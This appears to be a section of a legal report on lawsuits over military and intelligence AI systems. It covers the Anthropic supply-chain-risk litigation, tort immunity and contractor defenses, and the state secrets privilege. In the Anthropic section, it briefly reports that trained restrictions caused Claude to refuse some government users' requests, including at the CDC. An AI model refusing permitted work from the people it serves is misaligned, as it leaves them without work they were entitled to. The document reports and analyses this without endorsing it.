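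The government's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic did not object to that use.

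Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, 2026. She found that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon tests any new version before it replaces the old one. By then the government was relying on the worry that a future model might contain hidden changes, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government's remaining distrust rested largely on Anthropic's public criticism. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition.

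The government's own conduct counted against it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had noted that the refusals in an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but held that motive did not matter under the act. He also gave little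 weight to the lack of a remote switch, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. The company had received no hearing before the exclusion, but it had since seen the government's reasons and responded to them unsuccessfully. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Lin had found on much the same events that speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, so the two courts disagree on this point. They do not conflict on the definitions, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

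Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". She argued that because the word follows others like "sabotage", it refers to subversive acts carried out by deception and does not cover an open refusal to sell without conditions. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that the majority's definition makes any supplier a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

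Henderson makes the stronger argument about suppliers who are open about their terms. The majority is right that a military cannot plan around software that might refuse an order, but nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation went further and kept Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. The majority thought a "clean break" was reasonable because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

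### What part secrecy played

The events involved classified networks and a secret military operation, but the government defended both designations with unclassified evidence. Judge Lin describes that evidence as including Michael's memo, emails and sworn declarations. The D.C. Circuit docket, reproduced in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists no classified filing and no claim of the state secrets privilege.

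The government had ways other than the privilege to keep its reasons from Anthropic. The 2010 law lets the secretary limit disclosure of the basis for an exclusion, which then blocks review in a bid protest. The 2018 act lets the government give classified parts of its record to the judges alone. The government may not have needed either, because the main dispute was over what Anthropic had refused to sign. A suit over what Claude did during the Maduro operation would have required the logs, giving the government much more reason to invoke the privilege.

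### Where the case stands, and what it does to contract limits

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, but the one under the 2010 law does not.

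If the ruling survives, a supplier that insists on a use limit risks losing its Pentagon contracts and its place in other contractors' Pentagon work. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice. Outsiders know what Claude's contract allowed because the two sides argued about it in the press and then in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon, so the public may hear less about them.

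The ruling is much less of a threat to clauses on logs, test reports, audits and incidents, which give the Pentagon more information without giving any supplier a veto. But the Pentagon has to want these records, including the ones that would show its own mistakes.

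## Choosing a defendant and a claim

Barakat cannot enforce the Pentagon's contract for Maven, so a lawsuit over his arm would have to rest on a duty that someone owed him directly. He could sue the United States, the officers involved or the company that built the detector. Each choice has its own barriers, which a court usually considers before anyone asks for a secret document. Abolishing the state secrets privilege would not help a suit that would fail even if nothing were secret.

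### Standing and political questions

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Barakat's injury clearly qualifies, but people whom software has merely flagged have more trouble showing standing.

TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a product that compared consumers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it wrongly flagged thousands of people as potential matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue for damages because the company had sent their alerts to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files. By that reasoning, if an intelligence program wrongly scores an American as dangerous, that person probably has no claim for damages until somebody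 acts on the score or passes it on.

The plaintiff also has to prove the injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law and lost because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was about to. The Court rejected a suggestion that the government could tell a judge privately whom it was watching, since a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to learn whether he was under surveillance. Because the surveillance was secret, the government won without needing the privilege.

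Courts also decline to decide "political questions", which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. The government and its contractors often raise this defense in suits over military operations, and judges disagree about how broadly it applies.

### Suing the United States

The United States can be sued only if Congress consents, and for injuries that consent comes mostly from the Federal Tort Claims Act. Suing the ground commander personally does not get around the act's limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, the attorney general can certify that an employee was acting within the scope of their job. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant, and the employee stays immune even if the claim against the government fails.

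The Federal Tort Claims Act has more than a dozen exceptions, and three matter most for AI systems. The discretionary function exception covers decisions that involve judgment and rest on policy. Choosing Maven over another system, accepting its error rate or setting its alert threshold would probably qualify, even if the official chose carelessly. But an official has no discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that regulators had licensed it without safety data that the rules required. A rule that no detector may go into use before passing a certain test would also help a plaintiff, provided the plaintiff could learn that the rule existed.

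The second exception covers claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in time of war. The third is the foreign-country exception, which blocks Barakat's claim. Plaintiffs used to avoid it by alleging negligence at a headquarters in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), holding that the exception depends on where the injury occurred. Barakat therefore would not avoid it by arguing that engineers in Virginia had trained the detector badly.

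Service members face a further, judge-made bar. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The rule covers training accidents and treatment in military hospitals as well as combat.

Some people can ask the military for money without suing. The Army's claims regulations, in the eCFR, exclude injuries in foreign countries from the main claims procedure but provide other procedures for them. The regulations also exclude combat injuries but provide no other procedure for those, so the victim of a strike usually depends on the military choosing to pay.

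### The airliner and the Aegis system

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an air defense system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew identify and attack them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. A Navy investigation, released in censored form that August, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane as climbing while crew members reported it descending toward the ship. A trial might have examined whether the crew misread a good display or whether the designers should have made the altitude trend easier to see.

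Relatives of the victims sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and several of the companies behind Aegis for design defects, but the case never went to trial. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit first rejected the argument that the case raised a political question. It reasoned that courts had reviewed wartime seizures of fishing boats as far back as 1900, and that damages, unlike an order to change how the Navy operates, do not put judges in charge of military decisions.

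The government won on immunity instead. The court held that "time of war" included the undeclared fighting in the Gulf, and that the combat exception applied "whether those selecting the target act wisely or foolishly". The families had also sued under the Public Vessels Act, which allows some suits over government ships. That act has no written exception for combat, but the court read one into it.

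The opinion gave three reasons for the exception. Congress would not want sailors to worry about lawsuits in battle. It would make little sense to compensate only the few of a war's many innocent victims who were injured through negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to protect their own lives. The first reason applies much better to a crew with minutes to decide than to a company with years to design a display.

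The companies won too. They had no sovereign immunity, but the court held that federal law preempted, or displaced, the claims against them. In its view, neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but would have called the whole case a political question if he had needed to decide that. He noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates without admitting wrongdoing.

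The state secrets privilege played no part in the ruling, and the families would have lost even if the Navy had published everything Aegis recorded that morning.

### Suing the company

A contractor's best-known protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government had ordered a hatch that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it can show that:

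1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A trained model does not fit these conditions well. The Pentagon might require a detector to find 90 percent of vehicles in clear weather, but it would not specify that the detector should mistake a certain farm truck for a missile launcher. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that *Boyle* generally gives no protection when the product was a stock model or when the specifications were silent about the defect. *Boyle* used the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that requirement and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

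In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court contrasted a helicopter hatch built to government specifications with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. A detector that a company builds to an accuracy target looks more like the air conditioner, and a commercial language model on a classified network may be a stock product, so the contractor's defense may be weaker in both cases. The defense improves if officials picked the training data, set the threshold and accepted the known failures. There seems to be no ruling yet that applies *Boyle* to a trained model. The defense also requires contractors to warn the government of dangers they know about and it does not. This gives suppliers a reason to report failures, since a company that hides bad test results could lose the defense.

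Contractors have also argued that federal law blocks nearly any injury suit that comes out of combat. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Hencely* in April 2026, by six votes to three. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted Nayeb, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised Nayeb poorly, but a lower court ruled for Fluor because the company was part of a combat operation. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a contractor that followed military orders may have a defense, but Fluor had allegedly violated its instructions.

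*Hencely* did not overrule *Koohi*, and courts may still hold that a weapon's maker owes no duty of care to the people the military fires at. But *Hencely*'s reasoning helps a plaintiff who can show that a detector did not meet the contract's requirements, because that failure was not the military's decision. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued for stopping such suits early because Fluor might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders to shift the blame to the military. If he is right about the trials, the government will also have more occasions to claim the state secrets privilege after *Hencely*, since more cases will last long enough for the evidence to matter.

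The political question doctrine can still protect a contractor whose work the military closely controlled. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the dismissal of a suit over a soldier's injuries in a convoy in Iraq, because the military had set the trucks' route, speed and spacing. A company that supplied Maven's software could argue that military officers decided when to use it and what to strike.

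Congress can also bar a particular group from suing. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA tortured in secret prisons, sued two psychologists who had been contractors for the agency. According to Courthouse News, an appeals court held that a law barring suits over the treatment of enemy combatants by the United States and its "agents" protected the contractors.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

One suit against a contractor over its work in a war did reach a jury. In 2008 Iraqis whom American forces had held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI Premier Technology, which had supplied interrogators there. The company belongs to the same corporate group as the contractor in the *Percipient.ai* dispute. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, the plaintiffs began with 20 claims and ended with two: conspiracy to commit torture, and conspiracy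 to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Both rested on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over violations of international law.

The government claimed the state secrets privilege in this case over the identities of interrogators. Judge Leonie Brinkema let the suit continue, and the interrogators testified under pseudonyms. In November 2024 the jury awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensatory and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, affirmed the verdict in March 2026.

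Three months later the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) summarizes the 6–3 holding that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The Court left room for only three old offenses: piracy, violations of safe conducts and attacks on the rights of ambassadors.

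The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs answered that their claims corresponded to piracy because CACI, like the pirates, pursued profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign one, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The panel was not persuaded, and on August 28, in the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), it withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. On November 30, the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) announced that the plaintiffs had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. By the center's count, they had already overcome more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals.

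So the suit survived a claim of the privilege but later failed because it lost its legal basis. *Cisco* directly affects AI companies because it removes the claim that foreigners would most naturally bring against an American supplier of surveillance or targeting software.

### Would it fail anyway?

Take four people whom an AI system might harm, and suppose that every record is public.

A foreign civilian in Barakat's position would have more immediate problems than the state secrets privilege. He would lose against the United States because the injury happened abroad. Against the company, he would need ordinary tort law, either a state's or Syria's, and would have to persuade a court not to follow *Koohi*. *Hencely* gives him a better argument than he had a year ago. The filing deadline would also be a problem, since most states allow two or three years to sue over an injury and he lost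 his arm in 2019. Some states count only from when the victim could have discovered the cause, which might help him because Maven's role became public only in 2026.

Families of foreigners whom the military kills at sea may do better in court, because other statutes apply there. On October 14, 2025, one of the American strikes on boats near Venezuela killed Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians on their way home from farm work. Joseph's mother and Samaroo's sister sued in January 2026, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Burnley v. United States*. They rely mainly on the Death on the High Seas Act, which allows suits over wrongful deaths in international waters. Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* predicts that sovereign immunity and the political question doctrine will be the hardest issues.

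The United States (2026) moved to dismiss the suit in June, arguing that no federal district is a proper venue, that the relatives are not the people entitled to sue under the act, and that the Alien Tort Statute gives them no claim. The motion relies on neither the combat exception nor the state secrets privilege, though the government could still raise both. *Koohi* may not help the government much, because that decision described war as fighting with the forces of another nation. The relatives have since filed an amended complaint, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

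An American service member whom a missile battery mistakes for an enemy could not sue the government either, because of *Feres*. But a suit against the manufacturer could survive. The *Koohi* court recognized that Aegis existed partly to protect American sailors, so its reason for denying a duty of care does not fit them, and *Hencely* involved a soldier. The company would still have its *Boyle* defense, which depends on the specifications, the tests and the warnings. Those are the records the government most wants to keep secret. It claimed the privilege in suits over the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system, and the privilege can decide this plaintiff's case.

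An American on a watchlist has a claim if the listing has had concrete effects, such as repeated detentions at airports. Congress has waived immunity for many suits that ask a court to stop unlawful agency action rather than to award money, so sovereign immunity would not block a suit to correct the record. The combat and foreign-country exceptions also don't protect the government when a mistake injures someone in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a family to continue its suit over an FBI raid on the wrong house, a mistake an agent had blamed on a GPS device. The lower court must still decide whether the discretionary function exception applies. A family that the FBI raided because of a false face-recognition match would be in a similar position.

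A watchlisted person usually lacks proof of the listing. The government may refuse to confirm it, and the case can then fail for lack of standing before the privilege comes up. A journalist who believed the United States had put him on a kill list lost on appeal for that reason. Many of these plaintiffs would have a case if the records were public, so secrecy is a much larger part of their problem than of Barakat's.

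A rival inventor has the best legal position of the four, though not against the contractor. A small company might hold a patent on a method of finding vehicles in drone video and suspect that a Pentagon supplier has copied it. Crouch explains in *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* that a statute known as Section 1498 protects contractors who use a patent for the government with its consent. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit applied the statute to AeroVironment, which had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter.

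The same statute lets the inventor sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for a reasonable royalty. Because Congress has consented to such suits, the parties would dispute only whether the patent is valid and whether the software uses the method. Proving use requires the source code or a detailed description of the system. If the government withheld those under the privilege, the inventor could lose a claim that would otherwise go to trial.

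## How the privilege is claimed, judged and applied

Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the federal government defeated a 2026 suit over patented and copyrighted software for "object-based identification" by claiming the privilege. It is one of the closest cases yet to a suit over a secret AI system. The procedure for claiming and judging the privilege comes from a lawsuit over a 1948 plane crash.

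### The accident report in Reynolds

The plane, a B-29 bomber, crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the United States for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The Air Force refused because the plane had been on a "highly secret mission", but it offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show the documents to him alone. When the Air Force refused, he ruled that the government had been negligent, and an appeals court agreed.

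The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, a report for Congress, set out the rules that courts have drawn from the decision:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege, after personally considering the matter.
2. The judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose matters that should stay secret in the interest of national security.
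3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim.
4. If the claim succeeds, no amount of need can overcome it.

The justices never read the accident report. They reasoned that the widows could question the crew instead, and so did not need the report enough to make a judge inspect it. The widows then settled for less than the trial judge had awarded. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead civilians found the declassified report on the internet. It described an engine fire and the plane's lack of the heat shields that Air Force orders required. According to the families, it contained nothing about secret equipment.

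They asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had defrauded the Court. The Court refused, so they filed a new suit in a trial court, which dismissed it in 2004. The judge thought the report might have revealed something about Air Force engineering, even if it did not describe the secret equipment. An appeals court agreed in 2005 that there was no fraud, because the Air Force's sworn statements had an "obviously reasonable truthful interpretation".

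The courts may have been right to find no fraud, since the Air Force could have honestly feared that details of the plane would help the Soviet Union. But *Reynolds* shows the risk of trusting an official's description of a document. If the trial judge had read the accident report, he could have blacked out anything sensitive and given the widows the passages about the engine.

### Who makes the claim

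Only the government can claim or waive the privilege. Palantir could not keep Maven's source code out of a lawsuit by calling it a state secret. If Barakat sued only the company, then to claim the privilege the government would have to ask the court to let it join the case, and a department head would have to sign a declaration. Elsea and Liu note that contractors seem to have tried to claim the privilege on their own anyway.

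Judges sometimes protect documents even when the government has not formally claimed the privilege. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the inventor of a cryptographic device sued the government over a patent. The NSA's director swore that disclosing the documents the inventor sought would be a crime but never formally claimed the privilege. The court still refused to order disclosure because it thought insisting on a formal claim would achieve little.

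The government can claim the privilege in reply to a request for a particular document or before it has answered the complaint. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's declaration in a deportation case is typical in form. He stated that he had discussed the details with knowledgeable employees and that disclosure could significantly harm foreign relations and national security (Rubio, 2025). The government often gives the judge a second, classified declaration that the plaintiff's lawyers cannot read.

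### What counts as a reasonable danger

The government has to show a reasonable danger of harm, but it does not have to prove that harm would follow. *Reynolds* concerned military matters, and courts have since also applied the privilege to intelligence methods and relations with foreign governments.

The privilege can apply even when officials broke the law to get the information. In 2022 Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Supreme Court that it had "never suggested" that unlawfulness defeats the privilege. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes the passage. The government can therefore withhold the records of an illegal surveillance program if disclosing them would endanger national security.

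Information can remain privileged even after newspapers have printed it. Abu Zubaydah, whose suit against two CIA contractors failed because of a statute, also wanted the two men's testimony for prosecutors in Poland, who were investigating Polish officials over a secret prison where the CIA allegedly held him in 2002 and 2003. The European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland cooperated with the agency, and a former Polish president had acknowledged the prison. The CIA had never confirmed it, and its director, Mike Pompeo, claimed the privilege.

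The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a fact must be secret to be a state secret. It told the trial judge to try to separate what the contractors could safely discuss from what they could not. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an insider's confirmation removes doubts that press reports leave. Because the contractors had helped design the interrogation program, their answers would amount to confirmation by the CIA. Foreign intelligence services might then trust the agency less.

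Six justices voted to dismiss the request. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged but would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment without naming the place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the Court was pretending not to know facts that had been public for years. He thought the government mainly wanted to delay the Polish inquiry and avoid embarrassment.

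For Barakat, this means that Katrina Manson's book about Maven probably would not free a former Palantir engineer to testify about Barisha, because an insider's answers could confirm what the military has not. However, the decision rested on questions that assumed the prison was in Poland, and the Court left open whether a different request might succeed. A lawyer might therefore ask how the company tested its detectors on trucks, without asking which detectors were in use over Syria that night.

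### How hard the judge looks

A judge examines the claim more closely when the other side needs the evidence more. In *Reynolds* the widows had another source of information, so the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's claim without inspecting the evidence. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), people who accused the NSA of intercepting their communications had no other proof, and the federal appeals court in Washington approved a private inspection of the evidence. The court still upheld the privilege, so their case failed.

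The justices disagreed in *Zubaydah* about what to consider first. Breyer began with the danger and then turned to Zubaydah's need. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Alito, would have started with the need and rejected the request without examining the danger, because he thought Zubaydah barely needed the testimony. Thomas's approach would make it easier for the government to end a case with only a department head's signature.

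The mosaic theory also limits what judges feel able to examine. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), workers sued over hazardous waste at a secret Air Force site in Nevada. The Ninth Circuit held that if harmless-looking information belongs to a classified mosaic, a judge cannot order the government to separate it from the rest. In a suit over an AI system, the government might argue that the date of a software update or the number of night images in a test set is part of such a mosaic, because either could help an enemy work out what the system can see. But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, and a judge who doesn't know what the enemy already knows has little basis for rejecting the claim.

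### When the evidence goes, and when the case goes too

The mildest result of a successful claim is that both sides do without the evidence, as if a witness had died. Judge Anthony Trenga took that approach in a challenge to the no-fly list. He found that neither side needed the withheld documents to argue whether the government had treated the plaintiff fairly, according to *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that long tracked government secrecy.

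Other suits end because one side needs the privileged evidence. A plaintiff must have a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence on each element of the claim to win if the defendant offers none. The *Halkin* plaintiffs had unprivileged evidence that the CIA had targeted them, but without the privileged material they could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages. An inventor with no unprivileged proof of how the Pentagon's software works would lose for the same reason.

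The privilege can also defeat a plaintiff's case by keeping the defendant from presenting a valid defense in court. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant claimed that the FBI had rejected him because of his father's politics. The FBI said it had a lawful reason that was a state secret. The judges read its explanation privately and believed it. Judge Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that it would be a "mockery of justice" to let the plaintiff persuade a jury of something the judges knew to be false. The inventor could lose the same way if the secret source code proved that the software worked differently, even if a leaked manual seemed to show copying.

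Finally, a judge may dismiss a case because the secrets are so central that it cannot be litigated without disclosing them. Jeffrey Sterling, a covert CIA officer, sued the agency for racial discrimination. To win, he would have had to compare his missions and performance with other agents'. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit in *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005).

### Contracts that no court will enforce

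The Totten bar is a stricter rule that ends certain suits before anyone argues about particular evidence. William Lloyd spied behind Confederate lines, and his estate sued for wages that it said President Lincoln had promised him. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court dismissed the claim because a contract to spy requires both sides to keep the employment secret. It applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to two people who said that they had spied for the United States during the Cold War and that the CIA owed them support.

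The Court extended the idea to weapons contracts in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had agreed in 1988 to build the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy, but fell behind schedule. The Navy canceled the contract in 1991 and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies sued, arguing that the Navy had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The government claimed the privilege over that technology.

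Lower courts had let the Navy keep its claim for $1.35 billion while rejecting the companies' defense as impossible to litigate. The Supreme Court thought this unfair and left both sides "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door," so the Navy could not recover the money and the companies could not collect damages. It reasoned that both had accepted this risk when they signed a secret contract.

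The Court limited this result to government contracts where the privilege blocks a valid defense and too little evidence remains for a reliable judgment. A dispute over a classified AI system could easily meet that description. Suppose the Pentagon says a detector failed, and the company says it failed because the Pentagon never supplied secret training data. If a court cannot hear that defense, whichever side holds the money may keep it. The Pentagon would be safer if it paid only after the detector passed its tests.

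### The flight planner in Jeppesen

The government can also claim the privilege outside contract disputes with its suppliers, as it did in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). Five men said the CIA had secretly flown them to other countries, where interrogators tortured them. They sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, for planning the flights. The government intervened and claimed the privilege before Jeppesen answered the complaint.

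The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five. It was willing to assume that the men could make a prima facie case from public evidence, and that Jeppesen might have a defense that used no secrets. The majority still thought any trial would pose too great a risk of revealing secrets, because the company's work was part of a secret program and the privileged facts could not be separated from the rest. It suggested that the men might seek compensation from Congress or the executive.

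The dissenters would have made Jeppesen answer the complaint and then considered the privilege for each piece of evidence. That would have been a better test of the government's fears, since nobody had yet questioned a witness. A supplier of targeting software would be in much the same position as Jeppesen. Its own code might be ordinary, but a trial would have to examine what the government did with it.

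Courts also haven't settled what happens when a company challenges its own exclusion from government work. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, and said it had reviewed classified information as well as public evidence. A court dismissed Kaspersky's suit on grounds unrelated to the privilege. Elsea and Liu suggest that if the government had claimed the privilege, a judge might have sent the decision back to the department for lack of a complete record, or dismissed the suit because the government could not present its defense.

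Elsea and Liu think the government could also argue that it can claim the privilege in suits under the 2018 supply-chain act, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic. If that argument succeeded, the government might be able to keep its classified evidence even from the judges in a future case.

### Fazaga and the meaning of a valid defense

In 2006 and 2007 the FBI used Craig Monteilh, a fitness instructor, as an informant in the mosques of Orange County, California, where he posed as a convert. Three Muslims sued in 2011, accusing the FBI of gathering information on people solely because of their religion. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over information about whom the FBI had investigated, why, and how. The FBI said publicly that the operation focused on fewer than 25 people.

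Judge Cormac Carney dismissed almost the whole case in 2012 after reading classified declarations but not the underlying files. The Ninth Circuit revived much of it in 2020, relying on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires judges to review certain surveillance records privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The court concluded that Congress had replaced the privilege with this procedure for this kind of evidence.

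In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not displace the state secrets privilege. The act does not mention the privilege, and it directs judges to decide whether surveillance was lawful, whereas a privilege claim requires them to decide whether disclosure would harm national security. The Court did not decide whether the suit had to be dismissed.

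In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the religion claims again. It accepted that the evidence was privileged, but held that the government could not end the case merely because its defense relied on secrets. The trial judge had to read the evidence privately and decide whether the defense would succeed. The Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argued that privileged evidence must be excluded from the case and that judges cannot use it to decide who is right.

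This dispute matters to people who sue over secret software. For example, agents might detain a man after a false face-recognition match, and the agency might say it had a separate, secret reason to stop him. Under the government's rule, a good-faith defense is enough, so the agency could end the suit without anyone deciding whether the secret reason was the real one. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a judge would have to check. The government's rule protects the secret better, but it rewards an agency for having a defense that nobody can test. The Ninth Circuit's rule seems fairer, although the man's lawyers still could not answer evidence they had never seen.

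The Supreme Court did not resolve the question, because Monteilh changed his story. In the summer of 2025 he wrote to the lawyers that his sworn statements were "50-60% lies" or half-truths, and that he had organized the suit to take revenge on the FBI for letting police arrest him. He also accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of helping him submit false statements. The plaintiffs told the Supreme Court there was no reason to believe him.

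On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of "recent factual developments". The government had asked for this outcome as its second choice, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The justices did not say whether the Ninth Circuit had been right about valid defenses.

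The case is now before Judge David Carter. According to *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026), he met Monteilh privately on September 28 to deal with any state secrets before the testimony. *Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026) reports that the next day he told Monteilh to search his records so that no "surprise" note would interrupt the case again. The government had recently given the plaintiffs video from inside the mosques. Monteilh now says that the FBI holds emails that were "necessary for mass surveillance", which fits his original story better than his retraction. After 15 years, the plaintiffs still depend on an unreliable witness because the FBI records that could confirm or refute his account are largely privileged.

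### The Justice Department's own limits

In September 2009, after the Bush administration had used the privilege against suits over torture and surveillance, the Justice Department adopted a policy limiting its use. The department's lawyers would defend a claim of privilege only if disclosure could significantly harm national defense or foreign relations, and would seek no more secrecy than necessary. A committee of senior officials would review each request before the attorney general decided. According to Just Security, a national-security law site, the department also promised never to use the privilege to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to spare officials embarrassment.

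The department also promised to refer credible accusations of wrongdoing to an inspector general when a claim blocked them, and to report periodically to Congress on its claims. It sent Congress a report in April 2011, but few such reports seem to have reached the public since. FAS's *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*, written after the 2012 ruling in *Fazaga*, noted that the department had refused to answer a question from Congress and that it was unknown whether it had ever referred a case.

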